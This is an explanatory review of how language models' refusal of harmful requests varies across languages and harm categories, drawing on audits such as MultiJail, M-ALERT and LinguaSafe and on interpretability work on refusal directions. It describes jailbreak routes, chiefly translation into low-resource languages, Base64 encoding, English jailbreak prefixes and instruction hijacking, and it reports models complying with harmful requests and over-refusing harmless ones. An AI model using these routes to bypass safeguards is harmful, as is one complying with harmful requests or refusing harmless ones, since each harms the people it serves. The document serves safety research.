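# What uneven safety across languages and kinds of harm shows about how language models learn to refuse

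## What would it mean for refusal to be one concept or many separate associations?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. This training mostly works in English, but a model will often comply with a translation of a request it refuses in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 572 harmful requests to a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in each of 14 languages. It complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba.

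The gap also depends on what the request is about. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that the requests models handle unexpectedly badly in particular languages are concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. However, 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested failed most often in English.

This unevenness is a clue to what the training taught. A model might have learned one general concept of a request it should refuse, which works better for some languages and kinds of harm than for others, or it might have learned many narrower habits, with gaps wherever the training data lacked examples.

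### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers measure it

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its languages and knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. Safety fine-tuning comes later, on a much smaller scale, and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, either from examples of good responses or by rewarding responses that raters prefer. It can work with few examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. One of these models, trained on refusals in the usual format, complied with only 2% of a standard set of harmful requests. Models can also make the opposite error and refuse a harmless request, such as a question about where to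 shoot a good photo, which is called over-refusal.

To audit a model, researchers collect harmful requests, sort them into harm categories such as weapons, fraud or hate speech, translate them, and count how many the model carries out. The share it carries out is the compliance rate, so a lower rate is safer. Each pairing of a language with a harm category is a cell. MultiJail, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, has 10 languages and 18 harm categories, which makes 180 cells. It contains 3,150 requests, an average of 17.5 per cell.

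Some studies, including *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), calculate the compliance rate as one minus the refusal rate. This counts replies that neither refuse nor help as compliance, which matters in languages a model handles badly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that the average rate of harmful answers from four smaller models fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, while failed answers rose and refusals did not.

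A high-resource language has much text available for training models, and a low-resource language has little. The cutoff between them is a convention. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, counting those above 1% as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. Ivanova sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class, since Yoruba, with 47 million speakers, is in class 2 and Belarusian, with 5.1 million, is in class 3.

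A rise in compliance from 2% to 4% is a doubling, while a rise from 50% to 52% is a small change. Analysts therefore often compare cells in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. In an invented example, a model complies with 5% of fraud requests and 2% of weapons requests in English, and with 20% of fraud requests in a second language. The change of language multiplies the odds of compliance with fraud requests by 4.75 (from 5:95 to 20:80). If it did the same for weapons requests, the model would comply with about 9% of them. If the audit instead finds 30%, the excess in log-odds is an interaction, the part of a cell's result that the separate effects of its language and harm category do not explain.

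Other evidence comes from inside the model. A request passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Researchers can treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones, which gives a direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. If shifting activations along this direction changes whether the model refuses, researchers call it a refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models.

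A harmfulness representation is a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. It is distinct from the refusal signal and can be present when the model does not refuse. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), measured the two signals separately and found that some attacks suppress refusal without removing the harmfulness signal.

### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training generalises less widely than capability does, which they called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model ends up with abilities that appear in no safety example. When a request relies on one of those abilities, the model can follow the instruction, but its safety training doesn't cover it.

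Wei and colleagues' clearest example used Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read requests written this way, so 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them, and it complied with 34% of the 32 requests, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. GPT-4 was less safe here because it had gained the ability to read Base64 without safeguards to match. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not close such gaps and might widen them, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They listed translation among the other cases. Developers had claimed that safety training carries across languages, but the Base64 result made the researchers wary of assuming that it carries very far.

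Mismatched generalisation explains why gaps exist, but not what the model learned from the cases that safety training covered. Either a general concept that weakens on inputs less like the training examples or a list of memorised cues would produce the mismatch.

### Three accounts

According to the shared-concept account, the model learned one general concept of a request it should refuse and applies it across languages and topics. In the strict version, the model gives every request a single score for how much it calls for refusal, and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Once the model has understood a request, the request's language and topic make no further difference. The model can still refuse less reliably in Tajik than in English because it understands Tajik poorly, but this should weaken its refusals of weapons requests and fraud requests about equally.

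According to the surface-association account, the model learned many separate links between particular wordings, topics or languages and refusing, with no common judgement between the cue and the response. Such a model could understand a Tajik request perfectly well, and even label it harmful if someone asked, and still comply, because nothing in its safety training tied those words to a refusal. Kim and Kim state the idea most clearly. They describe a request *x* as carrying two signals, its meaning and its surface wording:

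φ(*x*) = φ_sem(*x*) + φ_surf(*x*)

Fine-tuning can attach refusal to a request's meaning or to its wording. A typical harmful training example contains both, so the example alone gives the model little reason to prefer the meaning. Kim and Kim found that stock apologies in the training responses make models rely more on wording. They offer the equation as a way of thinking and do not assume that a network separates the two signals, but it shows that refusal could depend partly on each.

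In the intermediate account, separate detectors for particular harms feed one shared mechanism that produces the refusal, and the quality of the detectors varies by language and topic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reached a similar account by tracing computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found internal units that respond to specific dangers, mostly in ordinary text, and that feed more general units that respond to many kinds of harmful request. They hypothesise that the model learns many distinct categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them. They compare the arrangement to a funnel and leave open how narrow it gets. This remains a hypothesis, and the method behind it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

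*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares English and several Indic languages. It found that harm detection in the middle layers used nearly the same direction in every language, while the later change that accompanies a refusal used an almost unrelated one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusing harmful requests with declining requests because the model lacks the knowledge. It describes a different order, in which both begin with a common commitment to refuse and only later take on features specific to their type.

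The intermediate and surface-association accounts are less distinct than their names suggest, because a funnel with thousands of very narrow detectors would behave much like a list of memorised cues. The accounts differ on whether the detectors respond to meaning, and so still work after paraphrase and translation, and on whether they lead to refusal through a shared process.

| Account | Table of failures | Inside the model | Training in one language or on one topic |
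|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | Each language and each harm category shifts the log-odds of compliance by its own fixed amount; interactions are near zero | One refusal direction and one harm signal serve all languages and topics | Refusal rises wherever the model understands the request |
| Surface associations | Interactions are large and irregular, and follow the coverage of the safety data | Languages and topics have separate refusal directions | Refusal rises for similar wording, harmless requests included, and little elsewhere |
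| Intermediate | Mostly regular, with interactions where the model recognises a particular harm poorly in a particular language | One refusal direction, with harm signals of uneven strength feeding it | Refusal rises where harm recognition already works; weak cells need some data of their own |

The table of failures is the easiest of these to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. If developers included no safety examples in some language, refusal could fail to a similar degree for every kind of harm in that language, even if the model had learned only surface associations. The shared-concept account predicts the same regular pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harm generally refuse the others, and they infer a shared mechanism. The inference is reasonable, but it needs supporting evidence from the models' internals.

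Wang and colleagues reason that if the refusal direction represents something independent of language, a direction measured in one language should affect refusal in the others. The weaker form of this hypothesis covers only the direction measured in English, while the stronger form covers a direction measured in any language the model handles. Their results favour the stronger form among languages where the model is already fairly safe, but Ivanova's results show that it breaks down for Bashkir and Tajik.

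The shared-concept account and the intermediate one both predict a common refusal direction, so finding even a perfectly common one would not decide between them. Deciding requires looking at an earlier step, the recognition of harm. Aziz and colleagues point out that when a model answers a harmful request in a low-resource language, it may have missed the harm, or it may have detected the harm and failed to act on it. The model's answer alone doesn't show which happened. In their measurements, the signal of harm was usually present in low-resource languages but weaker.

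Training experiments address this question most directly because it is about how models learn. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training in high-resource languages alone did not carry over reliably to other languages. This is evidence against the simplest shared-concept account, provided the models understood the other languages well enough, but it doesn't rule out the other two accounts. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) point out that training to reduce toxic language transfers well across languages, while refusal training does not. The poor transfer of refusal can therefore hardly be due to a general failure of fine-tuning to transfer across languages.

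### Why the answer matters

Most safety training data are in English or Chinese, according to Yong and colleagues. Among the top-ranking models on a public leaderboard, they found 24 with a published system report. Of these, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers to find failures). Developers are relying on refusal to spread to other languages by itself.

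If the shared-concept account is right, that is a sensible bet, because better refusal training in English, together with better general command of other languages, would close the gaps everywhere. If the surface-association account is right, developers have to cover every combination of language and harm category with data, and MultiJail's 18 categories in a hundred languages would make 1,800 combinations. If the intermediate account is right, developers could do less work by finding the weak detectors and strengthening them, or by making the refusal step more sensitive to them. Aziz and colleagues tried this kind of repair, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust how an existing signal of harm triggers refusal. Refusal rates were then 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with 33.6 points for the better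 of two earlier methods. They add that new learning may be needed in cases where the model barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

The accounts also differ on how far an audit's results apply to languages it didn't test. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource, as Yong and colleagues note. If refusal is one concept shared across languages, those eight are a fair sample, and we can make a decent guess about the model's safety in a ninth from how well it understands that language. We couldn't do this if refusal were many separate associations, so the ninth language would need its own test.

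If refusal depends on one mechanism shared across languages, whatever disables it in one language may disable it in all of them. A developer who makes the mechanism more sensitive so that the model refuses more harmful requests in Yoruba may also make it refuse more harmless ones in English.

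## How much does safety vary by language and by kind of harm?

Five audits from 2023 to early 2026 break down their results both by language and by kind of harm. They use different requests, categories and scoring methods, so rates from different audits are not comparable. Comparisons within a single audit are more trustworthy. A model's average rate typically differs by a few percentage points between well-resourced languages, and by ten points or more in some low-resource languages, such as Bengali. Rates for one kind of harm in one language vary much more than these averages.

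### MultiJail and XSafety

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, assembled MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, with 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from Anthropic's collection of attacks. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. The researchers gave them to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4, then used GPT-4 to label a machine translation of each reply as unsafe, safe or invalid. Incoherent or irrelevant replies are labelled invalid, so the unsafe rate is a reasonable measure of compliance.

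In English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each complied with fewer than 1% of the requests. Across the other nine languages, the average was 10.2% for ChatGPT and 6.0% for GPT-4. Both complied most often in Bengali, at 28.3% and 12.7%. ChatGPT's rate rose as resources fell, from 4.3% in high-resource languages to 11.3% in medium-resource and 14.9% in low-resource ones. Some languages did not fit this pattern. ChatGPT complied with 18.1% of requests in Thai, a medium-resource language, but only 7.9% in Swahili, a low-resource language, the same rate as in Vietnamese, a high-resource one.

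Some of MultiJail's requests are tagged with more than one kind of harm. Deng and colleagues show ChatGPT's results as a heat map and single out two combinations, weapons in Bengali and substance abuse in Thai, as much less safe than the same categories in other languages. ChatGPT also did worst overall in Bengali and Thai, so part of the difference comes from the language. Separating the effect of language from that of the kind of harm takes a statistical model, such as the one Zhang and colleagues fitted to their own MultiJail results.

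The researchers also counted the requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one language. These made up 44.8% of requests for ChatGPT and 27.3% for GPT-4, well above the rate for any single language. If changing the language only shifted the threshold for refusal by a fixed amount, every request that succeeded in a safer language would also succeed in a less safe one, and the totals would equal the rates for Bengali, the least safe language, at 28.3% and 12.7%. If failures in different languages were independent, the published rates would imply totals of about 63% and 43%. The real figures are roughly halfway between. Some requests succeed in many languages, while others succeed in only one or two. Translation causes some of this variation because it changes the wording of every request, but the result fits poorly with the strictest version of the shared-concept account.

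The differences between languages almost disappeared when Deng and colleagues added an English jailbreak (text designed to override refusals). ChatGPT then complied with about 80% of requests in all three resource groups. The researchers suspect that the jailbreak affected the model's responses much more than the language did.

They also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model its developers trained specifically on Southeast Asian languages. It complied with 4.4% of requests in Thai, 2.9% in Vietnamese and 6.0% in Javanese, but with 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili, which that training did not cover. Training in a language clearly helped, but it's harder to say whether the benefit came from safety examples or from a better grasp of the language, because SeaLLM-v2 had extra training in both.

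Wang, Tu and colleagues released XSafety in the same month, in *All Languages Matter* (2023). It has 14 categories with 200 items each, in ten widely spoken languages. It is broader than MultiJail but less purely a test of refusal. Seven of the categories are kinds of harm, such as insults or crime. Six are ways of attacking a model, such as telling it to ignore the user's original question, and the last is a multiple-choice test of common sense about physical danger.

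ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the items in English, an average of 15.9% in the other languages and 37.4% in Bengali. The gap was narrower for Google's PaLM 2, with 10.3% in English and 18.7% elsewhere, mainly because it was less safe in English. Japanese was PaLM 2's worst language, at 29.9% compared with 21.9% in Bengali, and ChatGPT's second worst. Japanese is a high-resource language, so a model can be unsafe even in a language with plenty of text on the web.

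ChatGPT did worst on the common-sense test. Its next-worst category was goal hijacking, in which a misleading instruction is meant to replace the original one. In that category, it was much safer in English than in any other language. Outside English, it also gave unsafe replies relatively often on ethics and morality. Wang and colleagues then told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. Across three categories and four languages, this reduced the average rate of unsafe replies from 16.8% to 9.7%. In Russian the rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7%, so ChatGPT was evidently able to reply safely in Russian to most of the prompts it had failed by default. In Japanese the rate fell only from 23.7% to 20.3%.

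### The cells of M-ALERT

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) presents M-ALERT, a benchmark with about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, divided into 32 categories. Each category has an average of around 470 prompts in each language, compared with fewer than 20 in MultiJail, so chance explains much less of the difference between categories and languages. All five languages are high-resource, which makes poor comprehension a less likely cause of failures. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

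The researchers published the full set of cells for ten models. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the compliance rates in seven of the categories, in per cent, were:

| Harm category | English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 53.5 | 29.0 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| Tax fraud | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 32.3 |
| Theft | 0.2 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
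| Kidnapping | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Chemical weapons | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Ethnic hatred | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Privacy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mean of all 32 categories | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Propaganda is the least safe category in every language, privacy and ethnic hatred are safe in all of them, and English is usually the safest language or close to it. The clearest exception to these patterns is tax fraud in Italian. Llama 3 complied with almost a third of these requests in Italian and none in English.

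Moving from German to Italian multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.4 for propaganda, 6.3 for tax fraud and 0.6 for theft. If the change of language had the same effect for every kind of harm, as the strict shared-concept account predicts, these three factors would be roughly equal.

This is hard to see in the averages. Propaganda accounts for three-quarters of Llama 3's average in English. Without that category, the average would be 0.6% in English and 3.5% in Italian, so Italian would look six times as bad as English instead of twice as bad.

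After reading examples of these discrepancies, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the failures to gaps in the safety data for particular languages and ruled out the translations and the classifier as causes. Their explanation is plausible for a case like tax fraud in Italian, but they inferred it from the failures, not from the training data.

It fits propaganda less well, because the weakest language there is often English, the language with the most safety data. Compliance rates for propaganda in five of the ten models, in per cent, were:

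| Model | English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 53.5 | 29.0 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 44.9 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 34.8 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.6 | 31.5 | 14.1 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 37.7 | 17.8 | 14.6 | 17.6 |

On propaganda, four of the ten models were least safe in English and another four in German. Google's commercial model, Gemini, was least safe in German, while Gemma, which Google lets anyone download, was least safe in English.

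From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, compliance with propaganda requests fell by less than 9 percentage points in English but by at least 25 in each of the other four languages. Compliance with tax fraud requests in Italian fell to 0.3%, while compliance with kidnapping requests in Spanish rose from 3.5% to 13.4%. If one general concept of a harmful request governed refusals across all these languages and kinds of harm, an improvement this large in four languages should also have appeared in English, the language the model knows best.

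At least part of the English result may have a more innocent explanation. One English reply from Llama 3.1 that M-ALERT counts as a propaganda failure is an obvious spoof about a politician's love of burgers. Llama 3.1 refused the same request in German. The model may have learned to allow political satire in English and to be more cautious in other languages. If so, the difference would partly reflect what the model treats as harmful in each language. M-ALERT can't show whether the model is too cautious, because it has no set of harmless requests to test this. The English benchmark that M-ALERT builds on missed the propaganda weakness because its classifier had no category for propaganda.

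For kidnapping, by contrast, Spanish and Italian were the two worst languages in four models from three developers: Llama 3.1, Alibaba's QwQ, and Cohere's Aya 23 and Command. A weakness in one language and kind of harm probably reflects a model's training if only that model has it. When unrelated models share the weakness, the cause is more likely to be something common to all of them, such as the wording of the translated requests.

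Friedrich and colleagues also used M-ALERT to calculate how often a model's replies to the same prompt got the same verdict in all five languages. The verdicts matched for 97.2% of prompts with Gemma 2, 95.5% with GPT-4o, 89.4% with Llama 3 and only 44.7% with Aya 23. None of the ten models scored 100%, which even a model with a high failure rate could do if it failed on the same prompts in every language.

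### The joint government test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in ten languages. AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran it together. The report calls the models Model A and Model B without saying which is which. The full set has 699 prompts in five categories, though some languages had only part of it. People who knew the language checked the replies, and their judgments overrode those of an automatic judge.

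The measure was the share of replies that were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Because some prompts were harmless, subtracting this share from 100% doesn't give the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests. Averaged over all languages, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and each language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. In most languages, protection was strongest against intellectual property violations.

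Both models were weakest on jailbreaking, especially outside English, though this category is a type of attack more than a kind of harm. Many of the prompts contain conflicting instructions, such as to keep a password secret and then to reveal it. In Japan's tests, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team looked at 127 cases in which the models' replies differed between the two languages, and the attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29.

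On privacy, by contrast, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. A common fault in the English replies was to begin with a warning and then help anyway, though this also happened in other languages and categories.

For both models, the average difference between French and English was only about one point, because larger differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Both did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of questions about private information, but 8 to 10 points better in English on the jailbreaking prompts.

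When the model failed in Farsi, its English reply was usually acceptable. In 496 comparisons, Vij and colleagues found 21 cases where only the Farsi reply was unacceptable and six where both were equally unacceptable. Often the Farsi reply was mostly safe but contained one piece of bad advice. For instance, when the model was asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, its English reply advised against direct contact, but its Farsi reply recommended talking to the neighbour. This is a failure of judgement within an answer, and it's not clear that a mechanism for refusing would have prevented it.

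These figures come from one run per language, with few raters, and different people rated different languages. The French and English raters sometimes disagreed about replies that were nearly identical. Even so, the researchers attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the model wrote.

### LinguaSafe and over-refusal

A model can look safe in a language because it refuses too much there. *LinguaSafe*, by Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), is the only one of the five audits to score excessive refusal separately. Its 45,000 items cover 12 languages, including Hungarian, Serbian and Malay. Some are translations, some are adaptations to local culture, and others come from online forums and social media in the language itself. They are sorted into five domains of harm and four levels of severity, and the lowest level consists of harmless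 requests that look risky.

The main result is a vulnerability score, where lower is safer. It averages how well the model picks out harmful prompts in a multiple-choice test and how it responds when given such prompts as requests. A high score could therefore mean that the model recognizes harm poorly or that it fails to refuse.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall results of the nine models, but its scores varied widely by language. It scored 5.9 in Thai and 7.0 in Arabic, compared with 14.0 in English, 24.0 in Bengali and 28.3 in Hungarian. The benchmark classes Thai, Arabic and Hungarian as medium-resource languages. The low scores in Thai and Arabic came with high rates of oversensitivity, a measure that combines refusing harmless requests with labelling harmless prompts as unsafe. Ning and colleagues suggest that Claude was trained on too few borderline examples in these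 two languages.

So Claude was probably more cautious in Thai and Arabic, but not necessarily better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A single shared refusal mechanism could produce this result if its threshold varied by language. None of the other four audits can distinguish a change in threshold from a change in the ability to recognise harm.

Claude's results also varied by domain, from 1.8 for privacy and property to 21.2 for explicit content. GPT-4o's scores varied less by domain, from 19.9 to 24.8, than by language, from 15.6 in English to 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude's figures warrant some caution because the paper presents its language and domain averages as equal, but its 12 language scores average 15.5 and its five domain scores average 12.0.

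### Patterns across the audits

The most capable commercial models in these audits are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their developers have since replaced all three, so the measured gaps are those of an earlier generation. Developers' own reports add little information, since few of those that Yong and colleagues examined described multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

Some patterns recur despite differences in method. Safety varies more between models than between well-resourced languages. In M-ALERT, Aya 23 gave unsafe replies to about a third of prompts in every language and Gemma 2 to about 1%, while no model's average varied by more than 7 points across the five languages. Models tend to be less safe in low-resource languages, most clearly in Bengali, which was the least safe language for ChatGPT in both 2023 audits, for GPT-4 in MultiJail, and for three of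 the nine models in LinguaSafe. Attacks that try to replace one instruction with another also worked better outside English in both XSafety and the joint government test.

The safety ranking of languages depends on the model, except at the bottom. Thai was the second least safe language for ChatGPT in MultiJail but the safest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in LinguaSafe. English was the safest language for every model in XSafety, but for only four of the nine in LinguaSafe. In M-ALERT, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small were less safe in English than in any of the other four languages. English was also often the least safe language in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

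No category is weak everywhere. Propaganda and cannabis stand out as weak in M-ALERT, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that cannabis is legal in some countries, so a developer might reasonably want a model to answer questions about it. Hate speech is among the safest categories in M-ALERT for almost every model, but in LinguaSafe the discrimination domain was the worst for six of the nine models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The two benchmarks test different things under similar names. LinguaSafe includes subtle prejudice from real online discussions, which is harder to recognise than an open request for abuse.

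The combinations of language and harm where models are weakest vary the most from model to model. Llama 3 had a serious problem with tax fraud in Italian, but Llama 3.1 did not, and most of the worst combinations in one model are unremarkable in another. This is hard to explain if each language and each kind of harm has a fixed effect, but faulty translations, misjudged replies and small samples could account for part of the variation.

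## What can a table of failures reveal about the mechanism?

If a model applies a single concept of a request it should refuse, changing the language should weaken its refusals of every kind of harm by the same amount. Comparing differences in percentages, the obvious way to check this against an audit, can give the wrong answer.

### Why percentages mislead

An invented model has log-odds of refusal in English of 4 for fraud requests and 2 for weapons requests, so it refuses 98% of the fraud requests and 88% of the weapons requests. A second language lowers both log-odds by 2, which reduces the refusal rates to 88% for fraud and 50% for weapons. The language has the same effect on both log-odds, but the refusal rate drops by 10 points for fraud and 38 for weapons. Someone who looked only at the percentages would wrongly conclude that the model has a special problem with weapons in that language.

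The distortion arises because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100. Lowering the log-odds by 0.1 reduces a 98% rate by about 0.2 percentage points, but a 50% rate by 2.5 points.

Percentages can also hide a real difference. Suppose the model refused only 60% of fraud requests in the second language, with the other cells unchanged. Refusal would then drop by 38 points in both categories, which looks even. In log-odds, however, it would fall by 3.6 for fraud and 2 for weapons. The difference of 1.6 is a true interaction. The odds of refusing fraud requests in the second language would be about a fifth of what the separate effects of language and category would give.

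| Refusal rate (log-odds in brackets) | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98% (4.0) | 88% (2.0) |
| Second language, same shift for both | 88% (2.0) | 50% (0.0) |
| Second language, fraud cell changed | 60% (0.4) | 50% (0.0) |

Log-odds suit the strict version of the shared-concept account particularly well. Call a request's score *s* and the threshold for refusal *c*. Replies to the same request vary from run to run, so the score needs some random noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the familiar bell curve, then

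P(refuse) = σ(*s* − *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

and the log-odds of refusal are exactly *s* − *c*. A language the model reads poorly lowers *s*. If it lowers *s* equally for all harmful requests, the log-odds fall equally in every category.

This depends on an assumption about the noise. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) made the general point for experimental psychology that a response rate matters only as a measure of some underlying quantity, so an interaction between response rates means little until the researcher specifies how the rate maps onto that quantity. Any sensible mapping keeps higher rates above lower ones. A different mapping can therefore make some interactions disappear, but not a reversal, in which the same change raises one rate and lowers another.

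Friedrich and colleagues' results for Llama 3 contain a reversal of this kind. Compliance was lower in Italian than in English for propaganda, but much higher for tax fraud. No rescaling can turn these opposite changes into a single shared shift. Unless errors in translation or grading produced them, the strict shared-concept account is wrong about that model.

Rates also depend on which requests an audit contains. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the success rate of attacks on a model estimates a broader quantity that depends on the range of harmful requests, the standard for success and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable things. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. An audit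 that ranks fraud against weapons has a similar problem if its fraud requests are more blatant than its weapons requests. Interactions between language and category are less affected by this problem because they compare each category with itself in another language, so a difference in difficulty that is the same in both languages cancels out.

### Item response theory

Examiners face much the same problem when candidates answer different questions. They solve it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who got what right. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − β), where σ is the logistic function, θ is the candidate's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the candidate has a 50% chance, and each extra point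 of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Zhang and colleagues treat language models as the candidates, harmful requests as the questions, and safe replies as the correct answers. Their equation is

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i*, *j*, *L* | The request, the model and the language |
| σ | The logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability |
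| α_i | Discrimination: how sharply request *i* separates safer models from less safe ones |
| θ_j | The general safety of model *j* |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe model *j* is in language *L*, for all requests alike |
| β_i | How hard request *i* is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | The extra difficulty of language *L*, for all models and requests alike |
| τ_iL | The extra difficulty of request *i* in language *L*, for all models alike |

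The terms γ, δ and τ are zero in English, the baseline. The invented example fits this equation if α is 1, θ is 5, β is 1 for fraud and 3 for weapons, and γ is 2 for the second language. With these values, τ must be 1.6 for the changed fraud cell.

In the real data, α averages 2.72, and it multiplies everything inside the square brackets. A τ of 0.46, the median size, therefore changes the log-odds for an average request by about 1.25. If that τ is positive, the odds of an unsafe reply are about 3.5 times higher. Because α also multiplies γ, a language can affect some requests more than others even when τ is zero. This allows slightly more variation than the strict shared-concept account does, and τ measures the variation that remains.

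The replies alone can't separate γ from τ. Raising γ for Bengali by one and lowering every Bengali τ by one would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used two assumptions to separate them. They selected the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages as anchors and held their τ close to zero. For the other requests, they used a prior (a starting assumption about which values are likely) that pulls most values of τ towards zero but allows some to be large if the data support it.

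Both assumptions favour results in which each language shifts all requests together, with a few exceptions. The shared-concept account predicts the same pattern, so mostly small values of τ are weak evidence for it. A large τ is more informative because it emerged despite a prior that favours small values.

The researchers also tested their anchor selection on simulated data, planting gaps in up to half of the requests. When half the requests had gaps, with a realistic mix of gaps that raised and lowered safety, 27% of the selected anchors were faulty. When all the gaps lowered safety, 60% were faulty, which is worse than picking requests at random. If the surface-association account is right, a language that safety training left out could easily have gaps that nearly all affect safety in the same direction. The method would then tend to mistake many separate gaps for a general difficulty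 with the language.

### The English reversal

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them smaller versions such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model with up to four settings for the randomness of its word choice, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration responded to every MultiJail request ten times, producing 1.9 million replies, which GPT-5.2 graded. Compliance rates ranged from 2.3% for one configuration of Claude to 28.1% for one of Grok, xAI's model.

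English was the least safe language for 22 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Across the Grok configurations, the compliance rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, Grok's safest language.

Grok's reversal is strongest in the versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning. They complied with 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the versions that reason first. Reasoning therefore lowers compliance in both languages but doesn't remove the reversal. Without reasoning, the gap between the languages is about five times as wide in percentage points, but only about twice as wide in log-odds.

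The researchers repeated the analysis for 53 model configurations on a subset of XSafety. English was again the least safe language for 22 of them, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations in that group. Whether English is a model's least safe language therefore depends partly on the requests.

Poor comprehension does not easily explain the reversal, since these models presumably understand English at least as well as Bengali or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of replies from configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in low-resource languages. In a separate check, Grok rarely misunderstood the requests.

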